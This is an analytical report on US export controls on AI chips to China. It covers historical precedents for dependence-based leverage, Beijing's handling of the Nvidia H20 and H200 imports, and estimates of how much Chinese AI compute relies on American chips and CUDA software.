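Sliding-scale controls change the buyer's incentives, because the buyer can import better chips as its domestic chips improve. Rhodium Group considers the result an unstable equilibrium, in which Chinese developers want American chips for immediate use but face growing pressure to switch to Chinese ones.

Suppose, in the example, that Washington always permits chips worth 40 more than China's own. If China spends 8 a year to raise its chips from 60 to 90, the permitted imports rise from 100 to 130. China gains 30 a year whether or not a cutoff ever comes, so the spending is worthwhile even if China trusts Washington completely. A believable promise of steady supply therefore can't persuade the buyer not to invest under a sliding scale, although it could under a fixed limit.

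Washington keeps its leverage because the gap stays at 40, but to do so it must keep supplying better chips. It can do this only until the limit reaches the best chip that American companies make, or the best one that Washington is willing to sell. After that, any Chinese progress that American companies don't match narrows the gap.

Allowing exports only slightly better than the buyer's domestic chips, as Moolenaar proposed, makes the sales safer but gives the seller almost no leverage. If domestic chips are worth 60 to the buyer and permitted imports are worth 66, the buyer loses only 6 in a cutoff, plus the cost of switching away from American software.

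Removing the controls altogether would end the reward for domestic progress. Rhodium thinks this unlikely, and China would still remember the earlier cutoffs.

### What other sellers gained

| What the buyer depended on | Did dependence form? | What did the seller's side gain? | What ended or weakened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's computer designs, copied by the Soviet bloc from the late 1960s | Yes, on the designs and software | A rival that stayed behind, but no concessions | The collapse of the bloc |
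| American components, ZTE, 2018 | Yes, severe | A fine, a new board and monitors | China's turn towards making its own chips |
| Google's Android services, Huawei, 2019 | Yes abroad, hardly at all in China | Heavy losses for Huawei, but no concessions | Huawei's own operating system |
| American satellites and parts, from 1999 | Partly | Denial of the technology to China | European satellites |
| Chinese rare earths, 2025 | Yes | The end of some American controls | Stockpiles and new producers, so far only in part |

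Soviet computers are a good test of the idea that a rival will stay behind if it builds on American technology. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union largely gave up its own designs in favour of Ryad, a series of machines modelled on IBM's System/360. It announced the project in 1967, according to the CIA, and Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined two years later. Moscow hoped that copying IBM would save time and money, but a declassified American summary, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, reported that the work was at least three years behind schedule.

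Even a copy took a great deal of labour. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, a memoir by one of the managers, says the experienced staff could not cover all the work. According to the memoir, the arrival of many young graduates from two Moscow universities was the decisive factor in adopting IBM's software.

The Soviet bloc came to depend on IBM's designs although the West refused to sell it the best machines. The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through a committee called CoCom. In the 1970s, Time reported that Washington had blocked the sale of an advanced $13 million computer, and that Western experts put the Soviet lag at three to ten years. The bloc's dependence on IBM despite these restrictions counts against the argument that Chinese developers will stay with American technology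 only if they can buy the chips. However, IBM had no rival like Huawei, so Soviet engineers had fewer designs to choose from.

Soviet engineers had already copied the design, so nobody could threaten to withdraw it, and factories in the bloc went on to build more than 15,000 of the machines. The United States gained a slower rival, but it is hard to tell how much its export controls contributed. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that changes in Western controls during the 1960s produced corresponding changes in Soviet policy. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, cites a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. It gives more weight to the Soviet economy, which was bad at spreading and using the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese companies are good at both.

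Huawei may be attempting something like Ryad, the Soviet bloc's line of IBM-compatible computers. Rhodium reported in July 2025 that the company was working on software to let models built for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, run on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, Chinese developers could keep using CUDA without American chips, and Washington would gain no leverage over them by threatening to cut off chip sales.

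### Cutting off a company

American threats have worked best against ZTE, which had no time to adapt to the 2018 ban. It accepted a fine and a new board because the alternative was going out of business. But the ban also gave all of China a reason to invest in alternatives, and Farrell and Newman note that it appears to have led the Chinese government to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

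The ZTE case resembles AI chips in that Washington withheld components, but a phone maker without components has nothing to sell, while a data centre can keep running on the chips it already has. Washington also asked ZTE only to obey the law in future and pay for its offences. A demand such as changing Beijing's policy on Taiwan would be far harder to meet, and no plausible shortage of chips would make compliance worthwhile.

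Huawei had greater resources than ZTE. After Washington restricted its access to American technology in May 2019, Google stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could keep using Android's open-source code, but few Europeans wanted a phone without Google's app store. Huawei's sales abroad collapsed, partly because Washington later restricted its chip supply too. Buyers in China lost little because Beijing had blocked most Google services years earlier.

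Huawei relied on this home market while it replaced Android in stages. Its HarmonyOS system at first ran Android apps, which gave developers time to write native versions. In 2024 the company launched HarmonyOS Next, which does not depend on Android. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Huawei as "arguably stronger" than before the restrictions. That seems overstated, given the foreign customers Huawei lost, but the cutoff did not win concessions from the company or Beijing. Washington mostly wanted to contain Huawei, so the company had little room to bargain for an end to the ban.

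Android is the closest precedent for CUDA, because both owe much of their strength to software that outside developers have written for them. Huawei needed about five years to do without Android. Replacing CUDA could go faster, since a few large companies buy most AI chips and Huawei doesn't have to win over millions of consumers. It could also take longer, because Huawei can copy an operating system onto any number of phones for almost nothing but has to manufacture every AI chip.

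### Losing customers to a third country

A cutoff can also create business for another country's suppliers. In the 1990s, American manufacturers sold communications satellites around the world and sent some up on Chinese rockets. Congress grew alarmed that two of these manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches, so it put satellites under the State Department's stricter arms export rules, starting in March 1999.

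The stricter rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by offering a satellite it described as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. American manufacturers lost market share after the change, although a slump in telecoms hurt them too. In 2014, with Congress's permission, the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules but kept the ban on exports to China.

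In the satellite case, Washington was trying to deny China technology rather than win concessions, so the case shows only how customers and competitors respond to a cutoff. Buyers of AI chips have less choice than buyers of satellites had. Nvidia's strongest rivals outside China are mostly American, and nearly all of them have their chips made by TSMC. Washington can also restrict TSMC's sales to China.

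### Why magnets worked

China's rare earths are the clearest case of dependent buyers giving way to a seller. In 2025, Washington lifted its controls on chip-design software to get magnets again. Magnets go straight into products, and a car factory that runs out of them has to stop. They also cost very little compared with the cars and missiles that need them, so buyers had little reason to pay for a second source, but losing their only source did damage far beyond the price of the magnets. Beijing's demand was also modest, since the software controls were only weeks old.

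An earlier disruption had not ended this dependence. In 2010, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped or slowed after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan responded by financing the Australian producer Lynas and finding ways to use less rare earth material. The US mining company Molycorp borrowed heavily to expand, then went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. Most buyers stayed with China because it was cheaper. This fits the model of Clayton and colleagues, in which a hegemon can build its power by keeping its exports cheap.

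Chinese pressure has limits too. War on the Rocks reports that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia hold about a year's stock of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, and that American government stockpiles could supply some defence manufacturers for several months. China also can't target its restrictions precisely. Its leverage comes from the scale of its refining, so a restriction disturbs the whole market. After a disruption to shipments in August 2025, China's own benchmark price for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, a main ingredient of strong magnets, rose about 40 percent.

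Washington has begun to pay for alternatives. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to take a large stake in MP Materials, which runs Molycorp's old mine in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee protects it from the low prices that ruined Molycorp.

AI chips resemble rare earths in that one country dominates a product that others can't quickly replace. But the chips keep working for years, and they are expensive enough that buyers have always had a reason to look for cheaper alternatives. The AI industry's closest equivalent to rare-earth magnets is high-bandwidth memory, because every new AI chip needs its own supply, and a Chinese factory that runs out can't finish any more chips. Washington already restricts sales of this memory to China, though, so it has little trade left to threaten, and Chinese companies stockpiled it before the restrictions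 took effect.

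## Did China accept the offer?

Chinese companies wanted far more American chips than their government let them buy. Chinese regulators steered them away from the H20 in 2025 and kept most H200s out of the mainland in 2026, though several large firms got about 10,000 each. Beijing has explained little of this in public, so most of what is known about its decisions comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

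### A security complaint and an insult

Chinese customers clearly wanted the H20 at first. They bought $4.6 billion worth in the quarter when Washington stopped the sales. After Washington issued the licences in August 2025, Kress told investors that Nvidia might sell another $2 billion to $5 billion worth by late October if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth, according to a summary of its November earnings call by the software firm VectorShift.

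Beijing made its first public move on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down from abroad. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such "backdoors". The complaint suited Chinese chipmakers, but it had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location. Egan and Sanders later recommended the same thing to enforce the H200 licences. Location reporting would help BIS police sales, but it also gives China a reason to refuse the chips.

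Officials then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. They never made this guidance public, and accounts of it come from unnamed sources. OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* relays a Financial Times report that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had spurred the guidance, and that some senior leaders found the remark "insulting". In China the word recalls the Opium Wars. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had also told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China.

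The insult in Lutnick's interview may explain the timing of China's policy, but the policy can hardly have been a response to it. China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for years, and it turned away most H200s long after the interview. Khawam thinks China used security concerns mostly as a pretext for protecting its own chipmakers and pressing for better American chips.

In *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress attributed the missing orders to geopolitical issues and an "increasingly competitive market in China". Competition alone is a weak explanation for a fall of about 99 percent in two quarters, because Huawei could make only a few hundred thousand AI chips that year. The official guidance probably caused most of the fall.

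### The H200 at the border

After Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told the big technology companies to pause their orders, according to Khawam. In January, the same week BIS opened the chip to case-by-case review, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese customs officials had told clearance agents the H200 could not enter the country.

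Chinese companies had strong reasons to welcome the offer. At a conference in Beijing that month, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because China was short of compute. Khawam describes demand from Chinese firms for millions of chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

By early March Beijing had given some large companies conditional approval to buy H200s, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips, but almost no sales followed. In May, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the H200 had yet to earn any revenue in China and that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments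 reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that each purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

Washington's conditions caused some of the early delay by slowing the first shipments. But by May, when about ten companies had been licensed, the main obstacle was in Beijing. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in mid-July that the number of licensed buyers was growing while deliveries remained negligible. An American trade official told Congress much the same thing that month.

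### A quota for training

On 8 July 2026 The Information reported, citing two unnamed people, that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to state how many it needed and why. Officials had not settled on a total, but it might be under 200,000. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cited the South China Morning Post's own source for the plan, but not for the 200,000 figure. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington neither confirmed nor denied the plan, saying only that China's position had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technology.

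According to these reports, a company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. Officials intended the H200s for training and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Analysts told Feng that this was a "middle-ground solution" to ease the shortage of training compute while Chinese chipmakers improved their products.

Inference is easier than training to move off Nvidia's chips, so reserving it for Chinese processors gives Huawei and its rivals a large market without stopping Chinese laboratories from training their next models.

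A quota of 200,000 H200s is small for a country. They have about the same total processing performance as 56,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B300s, and a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. But even 10,000 H200s are useful to one developer. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same processing performance as H200s. Leading models have needed much more compute since then, so 10,000 chips would no longer put a company at the frontier.

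In August the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) added that a few other firms might soon get similar shipments. The Financial Times said US licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, so each had brought about a tenth of its allowance into mainland China. Chinese regulators wanted most of the rest to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong.

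Hong Kong belongs to China but has its own customs border, so chips can arrive there without mainland import approval. A company on the mainland could then use them over a network. However, an H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 90,000 of them need 63 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, and Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them all. Permission to keep the chips in Hong Kong was therefore of little use to most buyers.

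### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Another source said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Beijing had still not approved bulk imports. Nvidia and the two Chinese ministries that Reuters contacted did not reply.

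Judging by prices, companies wanted the chips badly. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, and the H200 was by then a four-year-old design.

The quantities in these reports are easy to confuse, and they are not equally reliable.

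| Chips | Number | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington, December 2025 to May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,000 | Records released by a House committee |
| H200s that Beijing might admit in all | Under 200,000 | Two unnamed people, July |
| Delivered to ByteDance and to Tencent | 10,000 each | Two unnamed people, August |
| Held by Nvidia, mostly for Chinese buyers | 500,000 | The Financial Times, August |
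| Stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Two unnamed people, November |

Nvidia's accounts provide a check that doesn't rely on unnamed sources. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, which Kress said was 21 percent more than in the previous quarter. Revenue in the previous quarter was therefore about $89 billion, and H200 sales in China were less than 1 percent of that, or under $890 million. In the October quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. Sales there thus rose to at least 2.7 times their previous level, though from a very low base. The timing of the increase is consistent with reports that the first sizable deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent around August.

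To turn the money into chips, one has to guess the price. The servers that cost 6 million yuan in October had cost about 2 million a year earlier, or roughly $35,000 per chip with the rest of the server included. If Nvidia itself received between $25,000 and $35,000 per chip, then

$2.4 billion ÷ $35,000 ≈ 69,000 chips

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000 chips

That would be enough for seven to nine companies to receive 10,000 each, which fits what Reuters' source said about deliveries and the roughly ten companies Washington had licensed.

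A Hong Kong stock of 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion at $25,000 each, but Nvidia's licensed sales in both quarters together came to less than $3.3 billion. If the stock is that large, Nvidia has probably not yet counted most of it as sold. The Financial Times report from August also supports this.

The figure of 600,000 chips still seems odd. Chips that took the licensed route through the United States would have incurred the 25 percent tariff on arrival, whether or not China later let them in. The tariff on 600,000 chips would be about $3.75 billion, a very large sum to pay on unsold goods and far more than the roughly $600 million due on the chips Nvidia sold in the October quarter. The American official's testimony in July also implies that nearly all of these chips would have reached Hong Kong in under four months. None of this disproves the figure, but it comes from two unnamed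 people and warrants some caution.

### Why Nvidia stopped

Kress did not say whether the halt she announced on 17 November was permanent, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to explaining the halt. He said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He could have been referring to Washington, Beijing or both.

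Beijing's import limits are one likely reason Nvidia turned away customers, since it could not expect many more sales once the permitted buyers had taken their 10,000 chips. But it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter despite those limits, and companies don't usually refuse sales just because they have few customers.

Pressure in Washington may explain why Nvidia stopped the sales altogether. Huang had resigned on 12 November over personal conduct that the board said broke company standards. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that his departure brought closer scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales. The day before the announcement, the US government had issued new rules on Chinese customers' use of American chips in other countries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) concludes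 that Nvidia preferred to lose the sales rather than risk provoking Washington. On the day of the call, the board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

Nvidia could also afford to stop. According to a Chinese translation of the earnings call, 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), Kress told investors that customers renewing long rental agreements for Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price. Nvidia could probably sell its unsold H200s elsewhere, and it would avoid the tariff if they went to American data centres.

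The halt in shipments is poor evidence of what China wanted. Beijing had rationed the chips, but Nvidia stopped shipping them, and nobody has shown that Beijing asked it to.

### What was Beijing trying to do?

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. If avoiding dependence was Beijing's overriding aim, it would have refused American chips however good they were, and the evidence is mostly consistent with that. It held back the H200 as well as the much weaker H20, even though Chinese companies were short of compute and paying three times the old price.

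But Beijing made its exception for training, the work Chinese chips were least able to do, and so accepted some dependence where it was most likely to last. A government determined to avoid dependence would not have done this.

An order for another Nvidia product could further test Feldgoise's reading. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. The order was worth over $35 billion at list prices, more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its best quarter. The cards run Nvidia's CUDA software, so if Beijing lets them in, it will be hard to argue that it is refusing American technology. But Beijing reportedly blocked the similar RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, so these cards may not be delivered.

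McGuire offered a different explanation early in 2026, calling the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" because Chinese companies were so short of chips that any American supply would help them. If he is right, Beijing would be expected to hold out while a better offer seems possible and accept once it gets what it wants. The first part of that prediction fits events in 2025, when the United States offered the H200 after China refused the H20, although Nvidia's lobbying may have been the real reason for the new offer.

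The second part did not come true, because Beijing did not accept the H200 in bulk once it was on offer. Beijing might have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but Washington kept those restricted, and Xi's visit in September produced no announced deal on chips. A bargaining tactic also doesn't explain why Beijing eased its limits in July, when Washington had offered nothing new. If Beijing had needed the H200 and given up hope of better chips, it would have taken more than 10,000 per company.

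AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis made a weaker but more defensible claim. He told Khawam that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips "while also getting the best possible chip in the meantime". This could be true whether or not China was bargaining.

The China Semiconductor Industry Association's vice chairman, Wei Shaojun, argued in January 2026 that buying Nvidia chips would not weaken China's determination to develop its own. He told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". A government with that aim would admit American chips only in limited numbers, for work that Chinese chips do badly, and make companies keep buying Chinese ones. The plan reported six months later is very close to this. The conditional approvals early in the year, which reportedly required companies to buy Chinese chips too, also fit.

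Wei's account is the best of the three, but it faced an easier test, since almost any mixture of approvals and refusals can pass for careful management. Its most specific success, the division between training and inference, rests on unnamed sources. Wei speaks for an industry that gains from the policy and may not have known what the government would do. The quantities also fit his account poorly. If imports were helping China catch up, 10,000 chips per company was a very cautious amount, and leaving hundreds of thousands more in Hong Kong deprived Chinese developers of a good deal of training compute. Disagreement among the planning agency, the internet regulator and other officials could explain some of this, since an objection from any one of them is enough to hold up a company's chips.

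What Beijing does with the chips held in Hong Kong should help separate these explanations. If it is managing imports as Wei described, it should release more chips when a shortage holds up training and fewer as Huawei's chips get better at training. If it is bargaining, it should release them in return for something from Washington. If it mainly wants to avoid dependence, it should leave them in Hong Kong even if Chinese companies fall further behind.

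## How dependent is Chinese AI on American chips today?

Chinese AI still depends heavily on American chips, more for training models than for running them. Nvidia supplied only about a third of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, but Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries and use smuggled ones. With these included, American-designed chips probably provide about two thirds of the computing power that Chinese developers have access to. Washington has so far gained little bargaining power from this dependence.

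### New purchases

Chinese buyers took about 4 million AI accelerator cards in 2025, according to market research firm IDC's figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them (55 percent) and AMD 160,000. Chinese makers supplied 1.65 million (41 percent). Huawei supplied about half of these (812,000), followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 265,000.

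Chinese makers together overtook American ones in China's AI chip market in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and the chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon together had another 19 percent of the market, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If AMD's share stayed at 4 percent, Chinese makers had about 62 percent.

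IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia cards is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company's H200 sales in China came to less than $890 million up to late July 2026. At $25,000 a chip, that is at most about 36,000 chips, or 5 percent of IDC's figure. The rest may have been weaker cards that need no licence, older stock, or restricted chips that reached China illegally. IDC did not specify the products or say whether it had counted Blackwell chips.

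DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese makers will ship 2.12 million high-end data-centre chips in 2026, up 136 percent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure, presumably because IDC also counts weaker cards. DIGITIMES's growth rate therefore can't be applied to IDC's total.

Nvidia's share is larger when measured by spending than by units, since its chips tend to cost more. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Their companies spent 30 percent of their accelerator budgets on Chinese products and planned to spend 46 percent over the next year. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop leading models,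 so the survey provides little evidence about the big laboratories.

All these sources agree that Nvidia is losing market share in China. They don't show that its customers can easily do without its chips, because the US and Chinese governments both restricted sales.

### One Huawei chip or five H20s?

Unit counts are also misleading because the chips differ in both processing performance and memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a total processing performance of about 12,000, five times that of the H20, but its memory bandwidth is 3.2 terabytes a second, four fifths of the H20's.

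The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China has acquired about 1.5 million H20s and 650,000 910Cs. The American share of this stock depends on how one measures it.

| Measure | H20s | 910Cs | H20 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 million | 650,000 | 70% |
| Processing performance, in H20s | 1.5 million | 3.3 million | 31% |
| Memory bandwidth, in H20s | 1.5 million | 520,000 | 74% |

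Judging by their specifications, the Nvidia H20s in China are better than Huawei's chips at inference because they have more memory bandwidth, yet inference is the work that Beijing wants to move to Chinese chips. Huawei's chips look stronger at training because they have higher processing performance, but training is where developers have had the most trouble using them.

The choice of measure for chip performance will continue to matter. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's best chips takes more than three years to double, over twice as long as their processing speed. An old H20 therefore stays useful for inference longer than its processing speed suggests. The research group Epoch AI measures inference performance with an index that includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run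 AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its processing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### China's whole stock

ChinaTalk also estimated the total compute available to Chinese companies up to about the end of 2025. It converted each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
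| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese makers' chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

American designs make up 34 percent of the chips in China when only legal purchases are counted, and 50 percent when smuggled chips are included. If all the chips that Chinese companies rent are also American, American designs make up 68 percent of the chips those companies can use.

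A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need and reached almost the same total. The agreement makes the total more credible, but it can't confirm the split between American and Chinese chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers only chips that Chinese customers bought legally from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's largest source of compute, measured by rated performance. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated, from customs records and domestic production, that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to China. ChinaTalk includes rented chips and puts China's total at about an eighth of the world's supply. ITIF's figure of a quarter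 is well above all of these, but it covers data-centre computing in general.

Two adjustments would make China look more dependent. First, a chip's rated speed assumes perfect software, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver what their makers promise. If Chinese chips achieved only 60 percent as much of their rated speed as Nvidia's do, the 904,000 H100-equivalents would shrink to 542,000, and the American share of the chips in China would rise from 50 to 63 percent.

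Second, many of Huawei's chips are not wholly Chinese. A 910C contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and the older 910B contains one, so the 650,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs in ChinaTalk's count would need 1.9 million dies. Huawei probably obtained enough TSMC dies through Sophgo for all of these chips, although SMIC also made some dies. Here Huawei relies more on Taiwanese factories than on American chips, but Washington can restrict access to both.

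Countries with the same total computing power can also differ in what they can do with it. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. Nvidiana has about 300,000 frontier chips, tightly linked in a few data centres where tens of thousands can work on one model. Huaweiopolis has perhaps 50,000 frontier chips and makes up the rest with many weaker ones. Both can serve many users, but Nvidiana is much better placed to train a leading model. Real Chinese data centres show a similar weakness. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

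### What happened when developers switched

Developers have found it much easier to run models on Chinese chips than to train them there.

| Model | Work | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Training | Nvidia H800 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | Training | Nvidia H800 |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Training | Huawei Ascend |
| DeepSeek's planned R2 (2025) | Training | Huawei Ascend, then Nvidia |
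| Zhipu's GLM-Image (2026) | Training | Huawei Ascend |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Inference | Huawei 910C |

In 2025 Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models, ran DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei's 384-chip system. They reported that each chip generated more than 1,900 tokens (pieces of text) per second. Relative to each chip's rated speed, that was better than the published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. Huawei was testing its own product, but the result makes it hard to argue that Chinese companies need Nvidia chips to run trained models.

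Huawei has shown that training on Ascend chips is possible too. It trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them and reported using 30 percent of their rated performance. But Huawei designed the chips, wrote their software and built the model, so its engineers could fix faults in any of the three.

DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips is better evidence of what a customer faces. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use them for its next reasoning model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but technical problems persisted. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

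Other developers started with less demanding models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, began training some of its smaller models on its own chips in 2025, according to The Information. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. None of these was a leading language model. In July 2026, Chinese makers already had more than half the market, but *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Nvidia still led in the most demanding work. Beijing decided that month to reserve its limited H200 imports for training, which suggests that it saw the same weakness in Chinese chips.

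### CANN and CUDA

Moving code from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is difficult partly because the chips work differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the cores of an Nvidia GPU carry out the same instruction on many streams of data, called threads, at once. Programmers write CUDA kernels to suit this design. An Ascend chip has separate units for multiplying matrices and for other arithmetic, and programmers writing kernels in Huawei's CANN must manage how data move between them. They may therefore have to redesign a kernel that is fast on Nvidia's chips, as well as translate it into another language.

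Huawei is trying to narrow this difference. Its Ascend 950 chips are supposed to support programming with threads, which should make CUDA kernels easier to adapt. Huawei also said in 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code so that outside developers could find and fix bugs, as CUDA's users have long done. ChinaTalk still calls the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question, because independent testers have not compared them with Nvidia's under the same conditions.

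Prices suggest that Chinese companies are willing to pay a good deal to stay with Nvidia. In October 2026, sellers in China were asking about 750,000 yuan (more than $100,000) per H200, including its share of the server. Huawei's system of 384 910C chips reportedly sold for about $8 million in 2025, or roughly $21,000 per chip. The H200 was about five times as expensive, although its advantage in processing power and memory bandwidth is far less than fivefold. Nvidia's CUDA software probably explains part of this premium. But these prices can't be used to estimate the cost of leaving CUDA, because they are more than a year apart, the H200 price reflects a severe shortage, and Huawei may have sold its systems for less than buyers would have paid.

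Many buyers are leaving Nvidia's CUDA software anyway. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports, using IDC data, that China took 1.016 million non-GPU AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, slightly more than its 991,000 GPUs. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon made nearly all of the non-GPU chips, none of which run CUDA. Some buyers had little choice, but all of them now have a reason to pay for software that works without Nvidia.

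DeepSeek may soon try training on Huawei's chips again. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) mentions a reported plan for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei designed this chip for training as well as inference and rates it at about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. The order would equal about 80,000 H100s, nearly forty times what DeepSeek used to train V3. If DeepSeek trains a leading model there, CUDA will have delayed one of China's best laboratories by perhaps two years. But this is only a reported plan, and DeepSeek could use the chips just for inference.

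### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate. The newsletter asked the four biggest American cloud companies how much of their compute served firms based in China, and none would say. It gives the most weight to data centres in Southeast Asia, especially one that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes how Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in the region to sell computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

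In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. If so, they are using rented chips for some of the work for which Chinese chips are least suitable. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far. This reason isn't convincing, because the chips can exchange the data they constantly need from one another inside a single building in Malaysia while the engineers sit in Beijing. Chinese rules on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

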